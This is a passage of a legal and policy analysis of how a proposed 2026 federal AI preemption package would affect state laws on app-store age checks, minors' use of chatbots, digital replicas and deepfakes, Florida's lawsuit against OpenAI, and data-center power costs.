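The subject-matter scope that Blackburn's office described in June would have damaged these laws the most. The app-store laws had almost no defense against it. New York's and Massachusetts's stricter protections could have survived only if the negotiators had kept section 301 along with the rest of KOSA, and even then platforms would have invoked section 9 against the rules on age checks and parental consent.

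Broad preemption might have harmed the app-store laws less, although it is usually the worst outcome for the states. A clause that preempts AI regulation does not obviously cover a requirement that app stores check customers' ages, even if a store uses AI to estimate them. New York's law was more exposed because it regulates the algorithms that choose what minors see. Blackburn's March draft adopted the federal definition of AI, which includes systems that make recommendations, as personalized feeds do. New York could have kept its law under such a clause only if the clause exempted child-safety laws.

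## State laws on AI chatbots used by minors

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, counted 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026, and a bill in Hawaii was awaiting the governor's signature. Many of these laws focus on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend, partner or confidant.

If the June package had overridden Utah's app-store law, a similar federal law would have replaced it. State chatbot laws might have been overridden without a replacement, because the White House points of 8 June covered "state GUARD Acts" but the package left out the federal GUARD Act.

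### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first companion chatbot law with protections designed for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service or office work, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that do not sustain a relationship. Because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how a company markets it, a general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier conversations might count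 as a companion.

Some of the duties protect users of every age. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not one. The operator also may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing it from producing content that encourages or depicts suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details.

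Other duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then tell the minor that the chatbot is AI and, during long sessions, remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. SB 243 does not require operators to check ages, so an operator that does not know its users' ages can avoid these duties.

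Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services.

### New York, Nebraska and Washington

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, two months before California's, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The law requires operators to tell every user, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), as published by Public.Law, does not require the opening notice more than once a day. Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to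 a crisis service.

New York is stricter than California about notices to adults, requiring them even when nobody could mistake the chatbot for a person. But its duties are the same for minors and adults. New York senators have considered a separate bill to keep companion chatbots from using features that are unsafe for minors.

Republican-led states also passed chatbot laws in 2026. Nebraska's legislature passed its Conversational AI Safety Act 49–0, and Governor Jim Pillen signed it on 14 April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nebraska LB 1185 Conversational AI Safety Act 2026* (2026). Operators may not present a chatbot as mental health care and must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company that supplies an AI model is not liable for violations by another company that builds a chatbot on it. Orrick's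 *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's.

Washington State went further than California on emotional manipulation. It restricts chatbots from imitating a romantic relationship with a minor, or asking a minor for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, according to IAPP's *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*. California's rules for minors cover sexual content but not romance.

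Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Nebraska's and Idaho's take effect on 1 July 2027, according to WashU Law. A federal statute passed in the summer of 2026 could have overridden all three before any company had to comply. It would also have removed protections already in force in California and New York.

### White House pressure on Republican states

The administration had been trying to influence Republican state legislators on AI for months before it met the advocates. The White House sent Utah officials a letter opposing a Republican bill on AI transparency and children's safety. A local advocate told Axios that this "mid-session attack memo" had doomed the bill (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*). Fifty Republican state lawmakers then wrote to President Trump objecting to the pressure on Utah and other states. The Florida Senate passed an AI bill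 backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, but the House speaker refused to take it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

The White House sought changes to bills in Nebraska and Tennessee that originally resembled California's and New York's transparency laws for AI developers. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* reported that legislators narrowed both bills to chatbots. The Nebraska bill was separate from the Conversational AI Safety Act. Much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources, but Senator Ken Yager, the Tennessee bill's sponsor, said at a public hearing on 7 April that he had amended his bill "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning, and that it now regulated "only chatbots".

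Two months after Yager's hearing, White House officials were asking advocates about preempting state chatbot protections for minors. Before then, Yager and his colleagues could reasonably have concluded that the White House would tolerate chatbot laws, partly because, according to the Associated Press, the administration had said it would not target state laws protecting children.

The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. The White House could ask a state to drop its rules for frontier developers without endorsing the rules that remain, and it could have wanted a national standard for chatbots later. But the package its officials described in June did not include one.

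### The missing federal GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026).

The committee's version, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would ban anyone under 18 from using AI companions. It defines these as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meet at least one other criterion, such as showing persistent affection or posing as a fictional character. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults. All chatbots, not only companions, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they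 are not human.

The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide. Each offense would carry a fine of up to $250,000. The maximum civil penalty for breaking the rules on age checks, disclosure and minors' access would also be $250,000.

Advocates at the White House meetings asked for this bill or other regulation of children's chatbot use, and some groups said their support depended on it. One participant, Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, thought officials were "receptive on the idea", according to the Politico article reposted by politicalnewsz1.

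No report from June shows that the negotiators added the GUARD Act. Mitchell reported that on 17 June advocates were still pressing for its inclusion. On 29 June the bill was still waiting for a separate Senate vote, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026).

A lack of Senate support does not easily explain the omission. Thirteen of the bill's 19 cosponsors were Democrats, whose votes the package needed. The cosponsors also included Blackburn and Mike Lee, who sponsored the App Store Accountability Act.

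ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, objected that the GUARD Act was a ban that would restrict free speech and take the decision away from parents. Under the bill, parents could not have consented to a lonely 16-year-old's use of a companion chatbot, even if they thought it helped. California's SB 243 lets teenagers use these chatbots with reminders and a crisis protocol, so replacing it with the GUARD Act would have changed the kind of protection as well as its strength.

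The GUARD Act would not by itself have required states to give up their chatbot laws. Section 7(e) leaves in force any state law "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the federal act. It does not preempt weaker state laws, so a company arguing that SB 243 fails this test because it lets minors use companions would still have had to show a conflict. The company could have complied with both laws by barring minors from companions and following California's rules for everyone else. Subject-matter preemption, however, would have overridden the state laws unless the negotiators kept section 7(e).

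The House took a less drastic approach in the KIDS Act, which would set minimum federal standards and let states adopt stricter rules. The text that House leaders prepared for the floor, *H.R. 7757* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on "safe chatbot use for minors".

### Whether the Kids Online Safety Act covers chatbots

The text of KOSA in the March draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office probably does not cover most stand-alone chatbots. It applies to online platforms, online video games, messaging applications and video streaming services that minors are likely to use. It defines an "online platform" as a service that "predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content", and a private conversation with a chatbot is not a community forum. If KOSA did cover chatbots, state chatbot laws would have fallen within the subject of the June package, but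 minors would have had some federal protection.

A lawyer could try to get around this by arguing that the chatbot is a messaging application. The draft does not define that term, though people ordinarily use it for services that carry messages between people. A lawyer could also argue that the service is a forum for user-generated content, but only if users create chatbot characters and publish them for others to talk to.

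The case is much stronger for a chatbot inside a social network or a covered video game. KOSA would require the platform to take reasonable care with any design feature that increases the time minors spend on the platform, and a chatbot that presents itself as a friend could be such a feature. The platform would have to try to prevent harms that include suicidal behavior, compulsive use and sexual exploitation.

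Even there, KOSA would have been a poor substitute for California's law. Its duty of care does not require a platform to prevent minors from "specifically requesting" content. That exception suits a search engine, but companies could have relied on it heavily for chatbots, because almost everything a chatbot produces is a response to a request. The duty also protects only people under 17. The draft does not specifically require companies to identify a chatbot as AI or refer a suicidal user to a crisis line.

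Blackburn's draft includes a separate duty of care for chatbot developers, which suggests that its drafters did not expect KOSA to cover most chatbots. ITIF's *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) pointed out that this duty repeats much of KOSA's wording. The drafters would have had little reason to repeat it if KOSA already applied to those companies.

The package's age checks would have given minors a little protection. The App Store Accountability Act would have required a parent's consent before a minor downloaded a chatbot app, but would not have governed what the chatbot did afterward. Developers would also have received users' age groups, so many chatbot operators would have known which of their users were minors. If SB 243 had survived, its rules for known minors would then have protected more children.

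### The chatbot rules in the March draft

Blackburn's March draft would have filled the gap in part through Title V, which contained the 2025 version of the GUARD Act "nearly verbatim", according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. That version required age checks for all chatbot users and a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot was not human. In April the Judiciary Committee limited the age checks to companion chatbots and dropped the 30-minute rule.

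The duty of care in Title I, unlike KOSA's, clearly covers stand-alone chatbots and protects users of any age. But Title I sets no deadline for the Federal Trade Commission to write the specific safeguards. If Congress had preempted state chatbot laws as soon as Title I took effect, companies might have had only a general duty of care to follow until the commission finished its rules.

| Protection in California's SB 243 | GUARD Act, committee version | Title I of the March draft | KOSA, where it covers the service |
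|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Required for every chatbot | Left to the commission | Not specifically required |
| Protocol for suicidal users | None, but a criminal ban on inducing minors to commit suicide | Left to the commission | General duty to reduce suicidal behavior linked to design features |
| Limits on sexual content for minors | Criminal ban | Left to the commission | General duty to prevent sexual exploitation |
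| Injured users' right to sue | No | No | No |

Nobody named Title VII, which creates a separate right to sue AI developers, as part of the June deal. Blackburn's office also didn't mention the chatbot duty in Title I in any June statement, though she may have meant to carry it over as part of children's online safety.

### The chatbot laws under each scope

If the package had preempted only state laws that conflict with it, the state chatbot laws would have stayed in force. A company can meet KOSA's duty of care or the commission's safeguards while giving New York's notices and following California's crisis protocol. Title I calls the federal safeguards "minimum", which suggests that states could require more. If Congress had also passed the GUARD Act, California's rules for minors would have mattered less for companion chatbots but could still have applied to general-purpose assistants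 outside the federal definition.

If the clause had preempted state laws by subject matter, the result would have depended on how it defined the subject. If the subject had been only the services that KOSA regulates, most rules for stand-alone chatbots would have remained in force, but rules for chatbots inside social networks could have been preempted. If the subject had been children's online safety, California's rules for minors would almost certainly have been preempted. A company could then have avoided those rules by arguing that its chatbot fell within that subject, while also arguing that KOSA did not apply because the chatbot was not a covered platform.

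New York's law would have been more likely to survive a preemption clause about children, because it protects users of all ages. California could have made the same argument for its crisis protocol and its notice to users who might be misled. SB 243 also keeps the rest of the law in effect if part of it is invalid. But if the negotiators had added Title I, which also covers adults, those provisions would have been at risk too.

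The White House points would have been harsher, because they listed state GUARD Acts whether or not the package regulated chatbots. The advocates who described the points did not define that term. A narrow definition might have covered only state bans on minors' use of companion chatbots, leaving California's and New York's laws in place. A broad one covering every state chatbot protection for minors would have removed California's reminders and sexual-content rules, and most stand-alone chatbots would have had no equivalent federal rules. The broad definition fits the rest of the list better, since the points also covered all state social media protections.

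A broad preemption clause would have overridden the chatbot laws in California, New York, Nebraska, Idaho and Washington unless it exempted child-safety laws that apply specifically to AI. An exception for generally applicable laws would not have covered them. Families could still have sued under ordinary negligence or product-liability law after a chatbot harmed a child, but in California they would have lost the right to minimum damages of $1,000 per violation. States could no longer have required chatbot operators to have a crisis protocol in place before harm occurred.

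## State laws on voice clones and deepfakes of real people

A deepfake is a realistic computer-generated image, recording or video of a real person doing or saying something they didn't. A voice clone is the audio version. More than half of the states give people rights over their name, image and likeness, according to CCIA, and several have added laws specifically for digital replicas. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right on the same subject.

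The evidence about preemption is firmer for these laws than for most other state laws. Blackburn's office listed the NO FAKES Act in both of its June statements, and in her speech of 17 June she named protection for content creators as an area closed to states. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill the next day, so its preemption clause was public while the talks continued. Mollenkamp reported in *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* that Blackburn called the bill "a critical component" of a single national rulebook for AI at the committee meeting. The main uncertainty is whether the package would have kept the clause as the committee wrote it.

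### The right to control a digital replica

The committee's text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), gives everyone, famous or not, the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It defines a digital replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. The replica must also depict a performance or appearance that never took place, or materially alter the fundamental character of a real one. The definition covers conventional visual effects as well as AI.

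The right is a form of property that people can license but cannot sell during their lifetime. An adult's license lasts at most 10 years and must include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's license lasts at most five years, ends when the minor turns 18 and needs court approval. Licenses under a union agreement that addresses replicas are exempt from these limits. After death, the right passes to the heirs for 10 years. They can renew it in five-year terms as long as they keep using the voice or likeness publicly, up to 70 years after the death.

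The law would prohibit making an unauthorized replica available to the public, so a person who cloned a singer's voice and never shared the result would not be liable. It would also prohibit distributing a product or service designed mainly to replicate specific people without permission, or marketing it for that purpose. This second prohibition would not cover a general-purpose image or voice generator, and its maker would not be liable just because a customer misused it.

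The person depicted can sue, and so can a record label that has an exclusive contract with a recording artist. Someone who posts a replica is liable only if they knew it was unauthorized or deliberately avoided finding out, and labeling the replica as AI-generated is no defense.

The bill exempts replicas used in genuine news reporting, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. The committee added protection for anyone whose replica resembles, purely by coincidence, a person who is not publicly known.

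### When platforms are liable

A platform that hosts users' uploads is liable only if it has received a valid notice or a court order, or has deliberately avoided receiving one. It must then remove the replica as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. Sites that mainly host users' material must also use digital fingerprints to identify and remove later uploads of the same work. CCIA said the duty to remove later uploads in the 2025 version went further than any state law.

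An injured person could recover actual damages plus the profits from the replica, or a fixed sum if that is higher. Under the fixed sums, an individual would owe $5,000 per work, and a platform that tried in good faith to comply would owe $25,000. A platform that did not try in good faith would owe $5,000 for each copy or display, up to $750,000 per work. The bill classifies the right as intellectual property, so platforms could not use Section 230 as a defense.

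A user who thinks a platform removed something by mistake can send a counter-notice signed in front of a notary. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, told clients that the content goes back up if nobody sues within 14 days. But the bill's text sets out what a platform must do if it "opts to replace" the material, so the platform can refuse.

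### The preemption clause

Subsection (g) preempts "any cause of action under State law" that protects a person's voice and visual likeness rights in connection with a digital replica "in an expressive work". A cause of action is ordinarily a right to bring a civil suit, so the subsection does not appear to cover state criminal laws. It also does not cover laws about something other than likeness rights, such as fraud.

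The bill does not define "expressive work." Songs, films and video games plainly qualify, but a fake celebrity endorsement for a diet pill may not. A state could argue that the clause does not cover a new law against such endorsements, and platforms would reply that almost any video is expressive.

The clause then protects three groups of state claims:

- claims about digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025, under statutes or common law
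- claims under statutes that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever their date
- claims that existed on 2 January 2025 against products or services capable of producing replicas

The clause would freeze most state law on replicas as it stood at the start of 2025. Donaldson described it as preempting "future state laws", but the cut-off fell almost a year and a half before the committee voted. A state that created a new right to sue over cloned songs in 2025 or early 2026 would lose it too.

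This combines the scopes discussed so far. It works like subject-matter preemption for new laws on expressive works and sets a floor for older laws.

The March draft seems to have taken the same approach. Manatt found that its Title XII copied the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act almost word for word. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) described a clause that preempted state claims over replicas but spared existing laws, as well as statutes on sexual or election-related replicas. In her December summary, Blackburn had promised to "largely" preempt state laws on replicas, and "largely" may have referred to those exemptions.

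The March draft contained a possible conflict that the separate bill lacks. Its general clause protected any "generally applicable law", including a body of common law, while Title XII preempted some common-law claims. If a state court had recognized a new common-law claim over voice clones in 2027, the general clause would appear to have saved it and Title XII to have overridden it. Courts usually let the more specific provision prevail, so the claim would probably have failed under Title XII.

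### Tennessee, California and Minnesota

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act was one model for the federal bill. It has protected people's voices since July 2024, according to Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under Revised NO FAKES Act*. Many of the claims it allows would fall under the main preemption rule, because a cloned voice in a song is a replica in an expressive work, but the words "in existence, as of January 2, 2025" exempt them, as Donaldson also concluded. The third exemption covers the suits Tennessee's act allows over tools made mainly to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission.

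Tennessee might have had trouble improving its law, however, because the exemption protects causes of action, not whole statutes. If legislators added a new right to sue in 2027, a court would probably judge it by its own date and find it preempted, even though the rest of the act was safe.

California's AB 1836 requires consent from a dead performer's estate before anyone uses a digital replica of the performer in a film, show or sound recording. The main rule would apply to it because it covers expressive works, but the law would survive because it took effect on 1 January 2025, one day before the cut-off. A second California law, AB 2602, makes some contract terms that sign away a performer's digital replica unenforceable. It would probably survive whatever its date, because it doesn't give anyone a cause of action.

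Minnesota passed a law in 2023 that lets people sue over sexual deepfakes made without their consent. Its date alone would have saved it from preemption. The exemption for sexual replicas matters more to states that legislate later, but it may not cover every sexual image. It uses the definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from the federal law on child sexual exploitation, which covers sexual acts and the lascivious display of the genitals, anus or pubic area, so a fake topless photograph might not qualify. A state that banned such images in 2027 would then have to argue that its law protects people from sexual abuse and has little to do with likeness rights, or that the image is not an expressive work. Both arguments are reasonable, but either could fail.

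States could also keep passing laws about election deepfakes, since that exemption has no cut-off date. The bill does not define "election-related". A fake video of a candidate conceding defeat clearly qualifies, but one of a senator discussing tariffs two years before the next election is harder to classify. The exemption also covers only statutes that "specifically" regulate these replicas, so a state could not use it to defend a new general law on impersonation. An election law that escapes preemption could still be challenged under the First Amendment.

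| State law | Words that decide the outcome | Result under the committee's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | "in existence, as of January 2, 2025" | Survives |
| California's AB 1836, on dead performers | The same words, by one day | Survives |
| Minnesota's 2023 law on sexual deepfakes | The same words, and "sexually explicit conduct" for most claims | Survives |
| A new statute on election deepfakes | "election-related digital replica" | Survives |
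| A new right to sue over cloned voices in songs | "in an expressive work", with no exemption | Preempted |

### The clause inside a larger package

The committee's clause would bar states from passing most new laws on replicas in songs or films, as Blackburn's speech had suggested. States could still pass laws on sexual and election deepfakes. Blackburn may have been simplifying, or she may have expected the package to go further than the bill.

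The results in the table would hold if the package had included the bill with only its own preemption clause. If the negotiators had added a general clause preempting state law on every subject in the package, it could have overridden the ELVIS Act and California's AB 1836 along with any newer laws.

A small change by the committee would have made that outcome more likely. The bill that Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced on 20 May said that nothing in "this Act" preempts the protected claims. The committee changed "Act" to "section". This hardly matters in a separate bill, where one section contains almost everything. In a package, the May wording would have let Tennessee argue that no part of the package could displace its law. The June wording limits only the section on replicas, so a preemption clause elsewhere in the package could still apply. The committee made the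 same change in several other places, so it was probably tidying the text. To protect the older laws, the negotiators would have needed to repeat or cite the exemptions in the general clause.

Blackburn had strong reasons to insist on that. She was running for governor of Tennessee and would have had difficulty explaining to Nashville musicians why her own bill had ended the ELVIS Act. In March she chose a text that spared existing state laws, which is further evidence that she wanted to keep them.

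Even if she had failed, people would have lost less than under some other parts of the package, because the federal right would have replaced much of what the states provided. The gaps would have been in criminal law and elections. The NO FAKES Act creates no crimes, though a separate federal law that Cruz sponsored already punishes publishing sexual deepfakes without consent, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) noted. A candidate depicted in an election deepfake could have sued under the federal act, but an election official acting for deceived voters could not have.

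Broad preemption, as in the White House's March framework, would have changed which state laws were most at risk. The ELVIS Act would have had the best defense because it protects voices and likenesses against unauthorized use by any method, so it resembles a generally applicable law. AB 1836 and the Minnesota law apply specifically to computer-generated replicas, which makes that defense weaker. The framework suggested a national standard on replicas with clear exceptions for parody and other expressive works, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*.

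### Objections to the clause and to the bundle

The technology trade group NetChoice objected that the clause preempts too little. The group argued that the clause would add federal rules to the state ones, and companies would still face dozens of conflicting rules, because it preserves every state claim that existed on 2 January 2025. NetChoice also argued that the gap between the $25,000 and $750,000 penalties would push platforms to remove lawful material.

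Broadcasters saw the same feature as a strength. In a letter quoted in TV Tech's *Broadcasters Back NO FAKES Act*, they praised the bill for creating a federal remedy "while also preserving certain state laws".

NetChoice is right that the clause would not have produced one national standard. A film that qualified for the federal exception for biographical works could still have led to a suit under an older state law with narrower exceptions. But "conflicting" overstates the problem, since a company can usually obey both laws by getting permission or taking the replica down. The clause would also have blocked most new state laws of this kind. To resolve NetChoice's complaint, the bill would have had to override the ELVIS Act, and it would have lost some support among performers as a result.

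In ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children’s Safety* (2026), Ash Johnson objected to tying preemption to bills still under debate, arguing that this could undermine the discussion of each. ITIF wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws in a separate bill and keep working on replicas. Loesel, who opposed the NO FAKES Act, also thought each bill should be judged on its own merits.

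The committee meeting eight days after ITIF's statement gave both sides some support. The committee approved the bill by voice vote with no recorded opposition, and the bill's backers ranged from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to YouTube and TikTok. Mollenkamp reported that four senators, including Cruz, raised concerns, mostly about free speech. None of the concerns she reported was about the preemption clause, so the remaining debate was over what the federal right should cover.

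ITIF's alternative had its own weakness, since the moratorium that the Senate struck in 2025 had also offered no federal protections in return.

Blackburn eventually tried to pass the NO FAKES Act separately, asking the Senate on 30 September to approve it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Coons called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and pointed to its hearings and markups. The bill did not pass. Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected that it might still penalize satire and AI-generated videos like those Trump shares, according to Raw Story's summary of a Politico report.

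## What states would keep, and the dispute over data centers

Both sides of the negotiation said states would keep some authority over AI, but Blackburn's speech of 17 June is the only account of the talks that describes what states would keep. Her March draft and the White House's March framework offer more detailed evidence, but neither bound the negotiators.

### The exceptions in June and in March

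MLex paraphrased Blackburn as saying that states could still regulate consumer protection and other matters outside her four areas through their attorneys general. Attorneys general enforce laws but do not pass them, so taken literally, this exception would let a state sue an AI company under an existing consumer-protection statute but not enact a new one for AI. Blackburn probably did not mean to be that restrictive, since she also said that preemption covered only what was in the bill.

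According to Fox Rothschild, the March draft's exception for generally applicable law includes common law, the judge-made rules behind most injury suits. The law firm Jones Walker found that the December version also protected "sectoral governance", which would presumably include a state insurance department's rules on AI. Blackburn's summary lists no exception for zoning or for a state's own use of AI. The draft had less need for one because, as Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) explained, it displaced state law only through clauses in particular titles.

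The White House wanted much broader preemption, so it needed a longer list of exceptions. It asked Congress to spare general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. It also wanted to spare zoning laws that determine where AI infrastructure goes and rules on a state's own use of AI, for example in policing and public schools.

The exception for states' own use was a real concession compared with the moratorium that the House passed in 2025. That moratorium exempted laws that streamlined zoning or procurement "in a manner that facilitates the adoption" of AI, according to text quoted by Center for American Progress Action, a progressive advocacy group. Under that wording, a state might not have been able to restrict its police from buying AI software, though it could have made those purchases easier.

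| Subject of state law | Blackburn's June speech | March draft | March framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection and fraud | Kept outside the four areas | General laws kept | General laws kept |
| Injury suits under common law | Not mentioned | Kept, unless a specific title displaces them | Probably kept, but not over third parties' unlawful conduct |
| Children's online safety | Closed to states | General laws and stricter state laws kept | General laws kept |
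| Placement of data centers | Not mentioned | No listed exception | Zoning laws kept |
| Electricity costs of data centers | Closed to states | No listed exception | No listed exception |
| State agencies' own use of AI | Not mentioned | No listed exception | Kept |

The June package would probably have protected general law in some form, because both March texts did and Blackburn's remark about consumer protection suggests the same. No one reported exceptions for zoning or for states' own use of AI as part of the June talks. If preemption had covered only Blackburn's four areas, a state's rules for its own police or schools would mostly have survived even without an exception. A rule that state agencies may buy only software tested for racial bias would have been less likely to survive, because it is close to one of those areas, "censorship and bias".

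### Laws that are only partly general

Even an agreed exception for general law would have left disputes about which laws qualify. The White House's wording covers "laws of general applicability", including "particular laws to protect children". That could preserve state laws written specifically to protect children from AI, or only child-protection laws that apply generally. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, thought the exception might leave child-safety laws aimed at AI open to preemption. The framework's section on children supports this reading. Its example is a state ban on child sexual abuse material, which applies whether or not AI generated the images.

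Nevada and Illinois have extended their bans on unlicensed therapy to AI chatbots. Because general licensing laws also bar unlicensed people from practicing therapy, the states could argue that they treat software and people alike. But Kraus pointed out that neither law lets a chatbot obtain a license. A company could therefore call the laws a ban on AI in one profession. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in an interview that the administration wanted to preempt state laws "banning particular verticals", meaning particular uses or industries. Under Blackburn's June description, the states would probably have kept these laws, at least for adults, because therapy is not one of her four areas.

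A California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The law mentions AI only to preserve ordinary injury law. If Congress had overridden it as an AI-specific rule, injured people could still have sued, but companies could have tried that defense.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida had not passed the AI bill its governor wanted, but Attorney General James Uthmeier still sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under older law on 1 June. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts. Four are based on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance.

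Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it gave false information and could encourage self-harm and violence. According to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), the state also says the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University asked the chatbot how to use his guns. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for minors into its products, including an age-prediction tool and parental monitoring.

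The state is seeking damages and up to $10,000 for each willful violation. It is also seeking court orders to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data on children under 13 without notice and parental consent.

An exception for generally applicable law would have protected Florida's whole suit. The state's trade practices act covers "any trade or commerce" and is not aimed at AI, and a state could make the same common-law claims against a company that sold a dangerous toy. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) makes the general point that "No law has an AI exemption", but a preemption clause without an exception for general law could have created such an exemption.

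Such a clause would have seriously threatened Florida's lawsuit because the complaint expressly disclaims any federal claim. It cites the federal children's privacy law only to show that OpenAI's practices are unfair under Florida law. Relying on state law alone probably helps Uthmeier keep the case in state court, but if Congress had overridden all the state claims, he would have had no case left without amending the complaint.

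#### How a broader clause could have reached the suit

Blackburn said in June that states would keep their authority over consumer protection but lose it over children's online safety. Florida's suit against OpenAI is based on consumer protection law, but many of its allegations concern children's online safety. Florida objects that the free version of ChatGPT does not verify ages, that children can use it without a parent's consent, and that its features encourage compulsive use. If the clause had preempted any state "requirement" on children's online safety, OpenAI could have argued that a court order or a damages award was such a requirement.

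The Supreme Court has partly accepted this kind of argument in tobacco cases. Federal law bars states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), most justices agreed that these requirements could include common-law duties, and the Court rejected claims that advertisements should have carried stronger warnings. But in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Court let smokers sue under Maine's unfair trade practices law because that law imposed a general duty not to deceive.

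By the same reasoning, Florida's claims of deception and fraud would have had the best chance of surviving. Its claims that OpenAI should have checked ages or warned families would have been less likely to survive. Claims about adults who relied on false answers would have fallen outside the subject of children's safety.

The White House's March framework could have weakened a different part of the suit, because it would have kept states from penalizing AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". OpenAI could have used such a rule against the claims about the Florida State shooting. Florida could have replied that it was suing over OpenAI's own decisions about design, testing and marketing, and that the White House wanted states to keep enforcing general law "against AI developers and users". Congress would have had to decide which principle prevailed when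 a general law held a developer responsible for helping a criminal.

Blackburn probably did not want to end suits like Florida's. In the June speech, she credited social media trials in New Mexico and California with showing technology companies that they had "a responsibility to consumers". According to PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal ‘Framework’* (2026), her March draft would also have let state attorneys general sue developers over defective AI systems. Florida could have used that federal right to replace some of its design claims, but no one reported that the June deal included it.

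Courts generally presume that a new statute does not change liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. Florida might therefore have kept its claims for past violations but lost some of the court orders it sought over OpenAI's future conduct.

### Where data centers go and who pays for their power

AI data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills if utilities spread the cost of new power lines and plants among everyone. Michael Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists used the 2025 spending plan of PJM, the regional grid operator, to estimate that customers in seven eastern states would pay at least $3.1 billion for grid expansions that serve data centers. E&E News' *What to know about Trump's AI deal* reported that Virginia's share was $1.4 billion.

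Blackburn said in June that states could not pass laws to protect communities from high electric rates. Yet the White House had wanted states to keep their zoning powers over data centers. Its December 2025 order had also directed that the framework not propose preempting state laws on data-center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

The two positions are compatible if states choose where data centers go while the federal government decides who pays for the electricity. But that would take away authority states already use, because state utility commissions set most household electricity rates. It would also leave states with limited authority over location. Kraus read the phrase "determine the placement" as covering only a fairly narrow set of land-use rules, and warned that the White House might treat other data-center laws as regulation of AI development. States enacted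 dozens of data-center laws in 2025, so a narrow reading could have put many of them in dispute.

Federal policy on electricity costs was mostly voluntary. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) asked AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" all the energy their data centers need. The seven signers were Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Expands a Voluntary Pledge to Protect Consumers From High Utility Bills*. Critics objected that no one could enforce the pledge in court.

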